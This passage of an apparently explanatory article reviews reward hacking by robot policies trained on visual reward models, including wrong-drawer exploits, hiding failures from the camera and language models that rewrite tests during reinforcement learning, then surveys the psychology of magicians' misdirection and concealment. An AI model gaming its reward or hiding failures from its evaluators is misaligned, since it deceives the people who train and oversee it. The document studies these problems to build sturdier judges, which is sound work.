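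With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks still scored well above 0.34, the mean of all attempts, so the comparison that worked for the drawers would have given the wrong prediction. One can apply the rule only after studying the particular policy enough to know which behaviours it trades off against each other.

### A check before training

The rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so it can serve as a warning before any reward training. Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy once over the test conditions, labelling each attempt by outcome and scoring all of them with the judge. If the wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, they will probably become more common during training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person can assign them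 from the videos, but only because the mistakes are visible.

The check gave the correct answer in all nine studies where it was tried, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. This is a strong record, but the studies are not independent. They cover two tasks, start from only three initial policies and mostly use some version of Robometer. The check also requires somebody to think of the failure in advance, since it compares outcomes that people have already defined.

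When the check raises a warning, training more gently doesn't help much. In the runs where the researchers tested policies at intervals, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Stopping early would have reduced these failures but also lost most of the gain in success. Scoring each attempt under the wrong instruction as well and subtracting the result doesn't help either, because the judge gives nearly the same score under both instructions.

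### Scoring a corrected scene

Their remedy changes the images. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the scene at each of the eight moments the judge will see. It moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, renders the images again and gives them to the same judge. If the arm has pulled the upper drawer open, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the arm gets no credit for moving it. The images of successful attempts change little.

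With this re-rendered reward, the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, so the check predicted that training would not amplify them. The prediction was correct. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true completion reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with the new reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

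Luo and colleagues checked that the reset was responsible. When they rendered the images a second time without moving anything back, wrong-object failures grew as before. They also tried the simpler rule of giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

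The method needs a simulator that knows where every object is, and it corrects credit for moving the wrong object. It would not help if the arm dropped a cube behind a box. Because the instruction names the cube, the method would leave it where it fell, with the box still in front of it.

### If a concealing behaviour appears

People who expect policies to learn to look successful can accept all these results. The reweighting formula depends only on an attempt's score and its initial probability, not on why the score is high. If one attempt in a hundred happened to end with a dropped cube out of sight, and the judge gave such attempts 0.61 when the average was 0.32, training would strengthen them by the same factor as the wrong-drawer attempts. The drawer experiments are therefore better evidence about the mistakes of a particular initial policy than about which kinds of behavior training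 reinforces. An arm that has learned to open drawers will quite often open the wrong one, but it is unlikely to hide anything, even by accident.

The formula also describes only how probability is redistributed among attempts the initial policy could already make. An attempt with zero probability stays at zero, however large the factor multiplying it. But actual training adjusts a network's weights, which can produce movements the initial policy rarely or never made. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their rule a first-order description and write that "fine-tuning also creates new behavior". Their check can't detect such behaviour in advance, because there are no examples to score. A rare behaviour may also be absent from 512 test attempts but appear among the 5,040 in a training run.

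Experiments with language models suggest that a model's starting point strongly affects whether it learns to cheat during reinforcement learning, but doesn't fully determine it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles and a test program that the models could alter. Only two of the eight learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which about 1.2% contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these models cheated in 80 to 90% of attempts at their peak, but another, Llama3.1-8B, still almost never did. The examples also influenced how models cheated. One model that had seen them nearly always rewrote the test, as some of the examples did, whereas one that had learned to cheat without them changed the puzzle's target number to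 one it could reach.

A low initial rate of cheating is also weak reassurance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted the step at which half of a model's attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point, while others that had hardly hacked found the exploit during training and soon used it often. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all mattered.

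The formula also ignores interactions between situations. A real network uses the same weights in all of them, so what it learns in one affects the others, which may work against elaborate tricks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect with a very small network and 64 multiplication problems, for each of which an automatic checker accepted one wrong answer as well as the right one. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong, and pure reweighting would have kept that share constant. When each problem had a different acceptable wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, it ended at 16%, though that increase was within the margin of error, and the direction of the change depended on the size of the training steps.

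If robots behave similarly, an arm trained in many layouts would tend to unlearn a trick that fools the reward model with only one arrangement of box and camera, because the same movements would score badly in the other layouts. A mistake that the reward model overrates in every layout, such as opening whichever drawer is easiest to reach, would not lose reward in this way.

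## The view that better-trained judges remove most of the problem

If a reward model gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer, engineers can try to train a better model. Researchers who build visual reward models tend to see exploits as symptoms of weak perception. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they give a judge little training in telling a grasp from a near miss. Training the judge on more failures, and on tracking what changes between frames, should leave a policy with fewer mistakes to exploit.

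### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward largely on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Since these demonstrations succeed, the researchers created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos off before the robot finished the task. Naturally occurring failures came from recordings in RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for real robots and score the results.

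The training set has 45,072 examples. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger RoboReward model's ratings were off by an average of 0.665 points on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.811 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the Google model that gave 5 out of 5 to a closed drawer.

The difference was much larger when the judges were used to train a physical arm. Success at opening the drawer reached 45% with the Google model and 80% with RoboReward. Success at moving the toy monkey onto a towel reached 10% with the Google model and 50% with RoboReward. One attempt at the towel task ended with the gripper apparently still holding the monkey above the towel, but the Google model gave it 5 out of 5 and described a placement that the video doesn't clearly show.

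The synthetic failures account for much of RoboReward's accuracy on this benchmark. Without them, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But the whole increase came from the Open X-Embodiment videos, where the researchers had made the test failures by the same relabelling and cutting as the training failures. On the RoboArena recordings, the error was 0.806 with the synthetic failures and 0.797 without them. The model had trained on other RoboArena recordings in both cases. Synthetic failures may therefore still help with robots that have no recorded natural failures, but this comparison doesn't show that they do.

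*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives a reason to doubt that better training removes most of the problem. Each method of producing failure examples teaches the judge to recognize only the kind of failure it produces. A video that stops early teaches the judge to give an unfinished task partial credit, but it doesn't show a slip or a dropped object.

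### Average error and rare mistakes

Lee and colleagues trained policies in simulation on judges of varying accuracy and found that more accurate judges produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts is a good predictor of how useful it is in training.

A reward model with low average error can still produce a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that, for a given data distribution with sufficient coverage, a low enough error guarantees low regret, which is the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems can remain when training penalizes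 departures from the initial policy.

This is possible because the test data and the trained policy contain the same behaviours in very different proportions. Suppose that in one test attempt out of a thousand, the gripper ends in an odd posture that deserves a 1 but gets a 5. This adds only 4/1000 = 0.004 to the average error, which nobody would notice next to RoboReward's 0.665. If training then finds the posture and repeats it in every attempt, the judge is wrong by four points every time. More generally, if a behaviour makes up a fraction $\delta$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, then

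$$\text{average error on that behaviour} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

A serious mistake can be ruled out only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\delta$, and $\delta$ is close to zero for a behaviour that the data hardly contain. The theorem is compatible with the correlation because the theorem concerns the worst case, while the correlation comes from three simulated tasks. Collecting failures helps because it raises $\delta$ for behaviours that are likely to appear during training, but it helps much less with a trick that nobody has thought to include.

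### Learning from comparisons

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The frames of a failed attempt have no obvious progress values, so they also trained the model to compare two videos and choose the one in which the robot better carries out the instruction. They only needed to know which attempt succeeded and which failed to train it on these comparisons.

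Some comparisons pair the right task with a different one. Others pair a normal video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, undoing progress. Each video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

To measure what each ingredient contributed, Liang and colleagues tested three versions on new recordings from three institutions:

| Training | Correlation of score with elapsed time, successful videos | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) | Mean score of successes minus failures |
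|---|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the judge ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The correlation with time, a common test of such models, hardly changes, because any score that rises steadily through a successful video does well on it. The other two measures improve greatly, but the best version still scores successes only 0.32 higher than failures on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

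In one recording, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's progress estimate rises and then falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. Robometer's response is the one needed for a dropped cube, at least when the drop is visible. But Robometer also overrated the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiments, so training on a million recordings had not removed that mistake.

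### A judge that describes what changed

The strongest evidence for this view comes from SOLE-R1, which Schroeder and colleagues published in March 2026. At each step, the model receives the latest frames and writes a short explanation of what has changed since the last step, whether the change brings the task closer to completion, and what remains to be done. It then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100, which is clipped and rescaled to give the reward.

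To teach this, Schroeder and colleagues produced 1.2 million explanations from about 41,000 videos. In simulation, they inserted random movements into demonstrations, after which the robot either stopped or recovered. The simulator provides the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, so a program could calculate progress and fill in a template. For example, if the first distance had shrunk and the second hadn't, the program would write that the gripper had moved closer but the object had stayed in place. Another model then varied the wording. For real videos, where these distances are unknown, the researchers reversed short sections and treated them as lost progress.

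They also added general exercises in spatial relations and in spotting differences between images. In a final stage, the judge itself went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on the difference between its estimate $\hat p$ and the correct value $p$:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \alpha\, e^{-|\hat p - p|/\tau}$$

$\alpha$ sets the maximum reward and $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the error grows. This stage was needed because the estimate is only a few characters at the end of a long explanation, so ordinary training puts little weight on getting it right.

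The researchers then used SOLE-R1 as the only reward on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots started with random movements and received no demonstrations or true success signal. With SOLE-R1, they reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. With Robometer and RoboReward, success was close to zero everywhere except in one set of simulated tasks, but both models had worked well on physical arms that had already learned from demonstrations. A robot that starts with random movements spends much more of its time in situations that no demonstration covers.

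### Undeserved reward and too little reward

To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted each task by perceived and true success. Perceived success is the judge's highest progress score during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the same average calculated from the simulator's or task's actual reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the judge's scores correctly reflected the robot's failure but didn't provide enough guidance for it to improve.

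Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models as judges were reward hacking. These policies had started from random movement, so they could not have learned the exploits from human demonstrations. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, most failures received low success scores.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
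|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on cues such as closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of each judge's failures, so they don't show how often each error occurs overall. The sample is also small, and the people who classified the failures had built one of the judges. But the difference in hallucinated success is large and is consistent with the plot.

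SOLE-R1's cautious scoring can leave a policy with little to learn from, because policies learn from differences between scores and nearly every early attempt may get the same low score. In the failed runs, robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept grasping it without moving it. Some of these near misses were necessary steps towards success, but they earned almost no reward.

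A cautious judge would help against the drop behind the box, because it would keep the score low once the back of the gripper faces the camera and the cube's position is uncertain. But it would also give a low score to an arm that had really lifted the cube in that position. The missed events are more worrying. In the cases Schroeder and colleagues describe, SOLE-R1 missed progress, so the robot got too little reward. If SOLE-R1 missed a drop in the same way, the robot would keep credit it should lose.

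In three further experiments, the researchers removed parts of SOLE-R1's training. Without the written explanations, progress estimates became flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of guidance. When the researchers trained only on expert videos, with some sections reversed, reward hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to get high progress estimates by hovering near an object, lining up with it or hiding a failure from view. Hacking also increased when the researchers removed the general spatial and temporal exercises. The results support the claims that training can make a judge harder to exploit and that reversed videos can't fully replace realistic failures.

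The same researchers caution that policies "can still exploit reward errors under distribution shift", meaning in situations unlike the judge's training data. They add that physical robots need separate safeguards.

### Judges from the second half of 2026

Later judges train on more realistic failures. For *DenseReward* (July 2026), Fang, Dong and colleagues caused physical accidents in a simulator. They shifted the target of a grasp so the fingers closed on air, turned off collision avoidance so the arm hit the table, and rotated the gripper in transit until the object fell. They automatically labelled each frame with a progress value that rises until the accident and then declines. Together with other recordings, these accidents made up a dataset of 27,000 attempts.

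On DenseReward's own test set, its estimates were off by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the larger RoboReward and 0.366 for Robometer. The comparison favours DenseReward because its developers chose how quickly the score should fall after an accident, and the other models had not been trained on that convention.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, edited images of successful attempts so that they showed empty grasps, wrong objects or grippers that hadn't let go. They also gave the judge a panel of earlier frames from the current attempt. In three simulated tasks, average success was 72.2% with neither addition, 80.6% with only the edited images, 75.1% with only the earlier frames and 86.8% with both.

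History mattered more on a physical robot that had to fit a block onto pegs four times in a row. Each round looks like the last, so two images aren't enough to tell how many rounds are complete. The robot completed 46 of 80 insertions with neither addition, 50 with the edited failures, 67 with the history and 71 with both. This is encouraging for catching tricks that depend on the order of events, since the judge can use what happened earlier to interpret an ambiguous image.

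However, neither project's simulated training tested whether a policy could live off the judge's mistakes, because the policy also received the true task reward. Xu and colleagues added the judge's score in a form that largely cancels out. If $\Phi_t$ is the judge's progress estimate at step $t$, the robot receives an extra reward of $\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, and over an attempt of $T$ steps these add up to

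$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\right) = \gamma^T \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

The method assumes that progress starts at zero and that the final state counts as zero, which makes both terms on the right zero. The judge can then speed up learning by rewarding the robot's progress early on, but a faked success doesn't increase the total reward. The terms in Fang and colleagues' formula don't cancel in this way, but a real success still earns an additional reward from the simulator.

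### Lost progress and missing evidence

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 judges, including RoboReward, Robometer and SOLE-R1, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The team had marked when each task moved forward, when progress was lost, and whether the camera showed enough to tell.

The judges were fairly good at comparing finished attempts. Robometer, RoboReward and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each gave their highest scores to a tenth of attempts in which complete successes were about twice as common as in a random selection. They were much worse at detecting lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images from a single camera, it detected 36% of the losses, and only about a third of the losses it reported were real. Robometer detected 26% and the smaller RoboReward model 4%, though RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most second-by-second changes.

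Robometer did better when a robot completed part of a task and then undid it, detecting more than half of these cases. But in one video, a robot that was putting books back knocked over the shelf. Only five of the nine judges shown lowered their scores, and two ended with a higher score than before the accident.

The wording of the instruction is another source of error. According to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a judge may reward the same attempt differently when the instruction is rephrased.

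Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that a judge needs to be more accurate when a policy optimizes harder against it. A roughly correct ranking is enough to pick the best of a few finished attempts, but a policy that trains on the judge's scores for thousands of attempts will eventually produce unusual ones, and the judge must be right about those too.

Some errors have nothing to do with perception. None of the judges could indicate that the camera didn't show enough to decide, and most judges that compared pairs of images still output progress when a view contained no evidence about the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues recommend a separate output for such cases. Engineers would still have to choose what reward to attach to it. A low reward would penalize robots that block the view by accident, while a middling one could encourage a robot to hide its fumbles.

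## Experiments on how magicians mislead people

Whether a sequence of movements counts as sleight of hand depends on the observer, and researchers have mostly studied human observers. Magicians have learned by trial and error what audiences overlook, and since 2005 psychologists have tested many of their tricks, often while tracking viewers' eyes. The experiments confirm that people miss events in full view and report events that never happened, but they give much less support to magicians' explanations of why.

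### Method and effect

Magicians distinguish a trick's effect, which is what the spectator experiences, from its method, which is what the magician does to produce that experience. For example, a coin may seem to vanish from a closed fist (the effect) because the magician never put it there (the method). *A framework for using magic to study the mind* (Rensink and Kuhn, 2015) notes that several methods can usually produce the same effect, and that a working method has to fool almost everyone in the audience.

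*A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) sorts misdirection by whether it acts on perception, memory or reasoning. To discover a method, a spectator must perceive the crucial event, remember it and understand what it means, and a magician can interfere at any of these points. This is broader than the definition some magicians use, which is drawing attention away from the method.

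In one example of perceptual misdirection, by the stage magician Blackstone, a duck escaped from a box and a technician chased it. While the audience watched the chase, somebody else removed the remaining ducks. Perceptual misdirection also includes blocking the view, as when a magician turns to one side to hide a hand going into a pocket. Kuhn and colleagues call blocking the view "masking" and distinguish it from tricks of attention because a determined spectator is less able to overcome it.

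Memory misdirection works on people who saw the event clearly. In an experiment that Rensink and Kuhn describe, people watched a video of a magician bending a key, supposedly by mental power, and putting it on a table. Half of them also received a suggestion that the key was still bending, and they were more likely than the others to report seeing it bend on the table.

Someone who sees and remembers everything may still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a magician asks a spectator to choose a number from one to four, then takes a correct prediction out of an envelope. The envelope held a prediction for every number, but the spectator assumes that the trick could end in only one way. Such mistaken ideas can be hard to give up. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 studies, describes a card trick with a simple secret: all the cards were identical. After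 people had heard one false and unlikely explanation, 80% failed to find the real one, even when the researchers ruled out the false explanation and invited them to look for another.

### The French drop and palming

The French drop is a classic way to make a coin vanish. The magician holds the coin up between the thumb and fingers of the left hand. The right hand approaches as if to take the coin, and its fingers briefly cover it. While the coin is hidden, the magician lets it drop into the left palm. The right hand closes on nothing and moves away as if carrying the coin. The magician then opens the right hand to show that it is empty.

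The method needs only a brief occlusion. Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015), in *Magically deceptive biological motion*, timed the movement at about 3.2 seconds, with the hands together for 0.9 seconds. The spectator sees the coin in the left hand before the hands meet and a closed right hand moving away afterwards, and assumes the most ordinary explanation, that the left hand passed the coin to the right. The drop is hidden, so this assumption leaves the spectator with a false belief about where the coin is. The reveal produces the effect by contradicting that belief.

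Magicians often strengthen the audience's false belief before they reveal anything. A performer may tap a closed, empty fist on the table while secretly tapping a real coin underneath, so that the sound seems to come from a coin in the fist.

Palming means hiding an object in a hand that looks empty or busy with something else. The hand itself blocks the view, and it may have to do so for much longer than in the French drop. The magician first grips the object out of sight in the palm. The grip makes the hand look unnatural, so the magician may use the hand for something that seems to explain its shape. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a hand that hides a card while holding a glass. The magician then makes a gesture, such as a pretended throw or transfer, to imply that the object has gone elsewhere. Later the magician can turn aside, drop the object into a pocket and show both hands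 empty.

Phillips and colleagues measured how well the French drop works on people who expect it. They filmed an expert with more than ten years' practice and a novice with one week's training. In half of the 68 silent clips, the performer actually took the coin. The clips showed only the chest, arms and hands, so viewers could not use the performers' faces as a cue. Thirteen students watched every clip twice and said which hand held the coin. They were right 74% of the time with the novice and 56% with the expert, compared with 50% for guessing.

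Another 20 students saw only fragments of the clips. They couldn't tell where the coin was from the hands' approach, whichever performer they watched. The novice gave the coin's location away mainly while the hands were together and, to a lesser extent, as they separated, whereas the expert gave away almost nothing at any stage. Motion tracking showed that the expert's hand followed nearly the same path whether or not it took the coin. With only one expert and one novice, the study can't establish what makes experts in general more convincing. The students also tended to suspect a trick when the transfer was real, so in many of the expert's successes, viewers were left unsure rather than convinced that a coin had vanished.

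### A cigarette dropped in full view

*Magic and fixation* (Kuhn and Tatler, 2005) studied a trick performed live for people wearing eye trackers. The French drop hides its crucial moment behind a hand, but in this trick nothing blocked the audience's view. Kuhn put a cigarette in his mouth the wrong way round and picked up a lighter. He noticed the mistake, turned the cigarette round and then showed that the lighter had vanished. While this held the audience's attention, he dropped the cigarette into his lap. He then snapped his fingers and showed that the cigarette had gone too.

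*Magic and Misdirection*, a later study of a cups-and-balls routine, found that only 2 of the 20 participants had discovered how the trick was done after one viewing. All of them discovered it on the second viewing. Their eye movements were much the same both times, and participants who were fooled looked in much the same places as those who weren't.

A video version gave similar results. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that more than half of 46 viewers missed the falling cigarette, even though the researchers had asked them to work out the method. Jarrett (2008) explained for the British Psychological Society that noticing the cigarette depended on where people directed their attention, which need not be where they looked. Psychologists use the term "covert attention" for attention to a place one isn't looking at, and "inattentional blindness" for the failure to notice a visible but unexpected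 event.

Some people who claimed to have seen the drop may have only worked out that it must have happened. A later experiment reduced this problem by using a simpler trick in which only a lighter disappeared. The researchers also made a version of the video with the fall digitally removed, to separate seeing from guessing. Most people still failed to see the lighter fall in the unedited video. De Lucas and Duñabeitia conclude from this study that people can miss such an event even when their eyes are on or near it.

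But where people look does sometimes matter. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, used a trick in which a coin moves from under one napkin to under another, in full view for about 550 milliseconds. Many people missed the coin, and their eye movements during the event differed from those of people who saw it. In another study in the review, people who knew the method in advance looked closer to the crucial event and noticed it more often. The safest conclusion is that looking at the right place can help people notice the event but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

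People also misjudge how they detect a trick's method. In an experiment with four tricks, those who noticed the secret believed they had looked at the crucial spot more often than those who missed it. Eye tracking showed that they had mostly noticed it in their peripheral vision.

### The magician's gaze

In the vanishing ball illusion, the magician throws a ball into the air and catches it twice, then pretends to throw it again while hiding it in his hand. Many people see the ball rise and disappear. Kuhn and Land, in *There's more to magic than meets the eye*, made two videos of this trick in 2006. In one, the magician's head and eyes followed an imaginary ball upwards on the fake throw. In the other, he looked at the hand hiding the ball. The illusion worked on 13 of 19 people in the first case and 6 of 19 in the second.

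People who saw the imaginary ball often said that somebody must have caught it above the top of the screen. Most participants also claimed to have watched the ball the whole time. But the eye tracker showed that, of the 19 people who saw the magician look up, 12 looked above his head on each of the real throws and only 5 on the fake one. Many of them therefore remembered seeing a ball where they hadn't been looking.

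Kuhn and Land concluded that the upward gaze helped to create the illusion. Their comparison couldn't establish this, because looking at the hand hiding the ball might have given the method away. In *No need for a social cue!*, Thomas and Didierjean (2015) separated the two explanations with three experiments on a total of 252 students. They hid the magician's head behind a black mask, or had him stare at the camera throughout.

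| Magician's face | Saw the ball rise | Same trick with the gaze following the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the hiding hand on the fake throw (Kuhn and Land) | 32% | 68% |
| Hidden behind a mask (Thomas and Didierjean) | 71% | 68% |
| Still, facing the camera (Thomas and Didierjean) | 88% | 73% |
| Looking at the hiding hand on the fake throw (Thomas and Didierjean) | 33% | 70% |
| Looking at the throwing hand throughout (Thomas and Didierjean) | 43% | 70% |

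So the original result replicated, but its explanation changed. The illusion is weaker when the magician looks at the hiding hand, but looking up does not measurably strengthen it beyond the effect of the throwing gesture. The apparent advantage of a still face in the table could be due to chance.

Gaze matters even less in the French drop, although the advice in a standard manual of coin magic is to look at the hand that seems to take the coin. Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, showed 96 people the sleight with the magician's face either visible or covered. In each group, 9 of 48 named the empty hand as the one with the coin. In a test with another 96 people, the trick fooled 12 when the magician's gaze followed the empty hand and 14 when it stayed on the coin. In an earlier study with a coin trick, showing the magician's face made the illusion less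 convincing.

Cole and Millett acknowledge a weakness in their results. In the first five experiments, the magician opened the empty hand before viewers answered, as is normal at the end of a vanish. Viewers could therefore see that the coin wasn't there, and only 21% named that hand. This makes a question about the coin's final location a poor measure of whether they had believed in the transfer a second earlier. In a sixth experiment, however, the hand stayed closed and still only 25% named it.

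Autistic participants were easier to fool with the vanishing ball than non-autistic participants, although researchers had predicted they would be harder to fool because they would follow the magician's gaze less. Both groups paid similar attention to the magician's face, but the autistic participants were slower to look at it and less likely to look at the ball at the crucial moment. De Lucas and Duñabeitia therefore attribute the difference to small delays in attention.

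### Curved and straight hand movements

The stage pickpocket Apollo Robbins believed that a hand moving in a curve holds a spectator's attention better than one moving in a straight line. *Stronger Misdirection in Curved than in Straight Motion* (Otero-Millan, Macknik and colleagues, 2011) tested this with Robbins as performer and co-author. Seven people watched videos of the French drop in which the right hand moved away from the coin in either a curve or a straight line.

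After the reveal, viewers' eyes tended to jump back to the left hand, which held the coin, if the movement had been straight. If it had been curved, their eyes more often stayed on the empty right hand. The curved movement usually led to smooth pursuit, in which the eyes follow a target continuously, while the straight one tended to produce a quick jump to the end point. Whatever the path, people who had followed the hand smoothly looked back less.

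This fits Robbins's prediction about gaze, but viewers' spoken answers about where the coin was and how the trick worked didn't differ between the two movements. The title's "stronger misdirection" therefore refers to where people looked, and the study doesn't show that the curved movement fooled viewers more. The sample was tiny, and the two movements also differed somewhat in speed and duration because a real person performed them.

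Cole and Millett tested related ideas with larger samples. The trick fooled 11 of 48 people when only the empty hand moved, and 9 of 48 when both hands moved equally. Moving only the hand with the coin, which magicians would consider a mistake, made no difference either. These experiments varied which hand moved, so they don't directly replicate the test with curves. They also share the problem of the opened hand.

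Some other intuitions of professional magicians have failed. Teller, of the duo Penn & Teller, suggested that the empty hand should tense as if it had taken the coin's weight. In Cole and Millett's videos, an exaggerated grip and snatching movement fooled 3 of 48 people, compared with 9 of 48 without it. The difference ran against Teller's suggestion but fell just short of statistical significance. Teller also thought that letting a ball fall from the top of an upturned cup would distract people from another ball he was secretly loading under the cup. According to *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller's “Cups and Balls” magic trick*, letting the ball fall distracted people less than lifting it off.

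### Expectations about hands and objects

If the magician's gaze doesn't explain the vanishing ball illusion, the most likely alternative is people's expectations about throwing. These could come from a lifetime of seeing objects thrown or from having just seen the magician throw the ball twice. *The Vanishing Ball Illusion* separated these sources by showing some people only the fake throw. Nearly a third of them still saw the ball rise. The proportion was higher when a real throw came first, so both general knowledge and what people have just seen contribute to the illusion.

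Sound can add to the expectation. In a version with a coin, a sound that matched the throw made more people see the coin rise, though it didn't make the experience stronger for those who saw it.

Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016), in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, tested whether gestures alone could make people report an object that the magician had never shown. They showed five silent videos to each of 420 people recruited online. In the first four, the magician handled a silver coin, a red ball, a poker chip, a silk handkerchief or a crayon, depending on the group. One of these four contained no magic, to check whether people would describe a trick just because they expected one. In the fifth video, the magician reached into a brass cup, pretended to take something out and mimed making it disappear.

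After each video, participants wrote down what they had seen. After the fifth video, 136 people (32%) described an object. Of these, 91 wrote only that the magician had taken "something" or "the object" from the cup, and 45 (11% of all participants) named a particular thing. Of those 45, 39 named the object from the earlier videos and six named a coin.

The 32% figure probably overstates how many people had a visual experience of an object. Somebody who writes that the magician took something out of a cup may be describing the obvious meaning of the gesture. This explanation is less convincing for people who named a particular object, and their ratings support their reports. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the impossibility of the events at about 29, compared with 8 for people who reported an unspecified object and 1 for those who reported none. But we can't tell from a written description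 whether someone had a false perception or formed a false memory a few seconds later.

The gesture has to be convincing enough to support the expectation. Most people are bad at pretending to grasp things, and their hand movements differ noticeably from a real grasp. Tompkins and colleagues cite research that found magicians' pretended grasps were much closer to their real ones.

### Timing and line of sight

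Magicians prefer to leave a gap between the method and the effect. After a false transfer, they may keep the empty hand closed for several seconds, because an immediate reveal would make people suspect the moment when the hands met. Yet in an experiment that varied this delay with a vanishing poker chip, viewers rated the quicker reveals as more magical. This doesn't necessarily contradict the magicians' reasoning, since a long delay may make the method harder to reconstruct while also weakening the impression that the chip was ever in the hand.

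Magicians can also exploit lapses in attention through timing. Kuhn and colleagues describe the moments just after a joke or a climax, when spectators relax, as good times for a secret action. Some physical evidence supports this. In one study that De Lucas and Duñabeitia review, viewers of the same trick tended to blink at the same moments, and their blinks clustered around the magician's secret actions.

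A hand can also block spectators' line of sight, and then no amount of attention reveals what is behind it. Cole and Millett argue that the French drop therefore doesn't depend on attention at all, because spectators already look straight at the place where the coin falls and the magician's fingers cover it. This probably goes too far for the whole trick, since attention may still determine whether spectators look back at the original hand. But it seems right about the drop itself, and it would explain why directing the magician's gaze elsewhere made so little difference.

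### Watching a trick again

Magicians have a rule against repeating an effect with the same method, and the cigarette trick shows why. It fooled 18 of 20 people on the first viewing and none on the second. The falling cigarette was visible both times, but people who had already seen the trick had enough spare attention to notice it. Knowing a trick's general structure can also help more people notice the crucial event.

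Forewarning and practice help viewers much less against the French drop. Phillips and colleagues showed their students 68 clips and revealed the coin's location after each answer, then showed the clips again without the answers. Accuracy was no higher the second time, for the expert or the novice. The students already knew that a sleight was possible and which two hands to watch, but even with practice they couldn't see behind the fingers.

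Repeating an honest action can even help the magician, as the real throws do in the vanishing ball trick. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe tricks that rely on the visual system's tendency to fill in the hidden parts of objects. These tricks can keep working on people who know exactly how they are done. In a related illusion, the space behind an object looks empty even though something is there, and learning the secret didn't significantly reduce how magical people found it.

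## Changes, unexpected events and moving objects that people miss

A magic trick usually exploits several weaknesses of human vision at once, so it is rarely clear which one made the trick work. Psychologists have studied three of them separately. People miss changes when something interrupts their view (change blindness), they miss unexpected events while attending to something else (inattentional blindness), and they lose track of a moving object among others that look the same. People who rate videos of robots have the same limits.

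### Changes masked by an interruption

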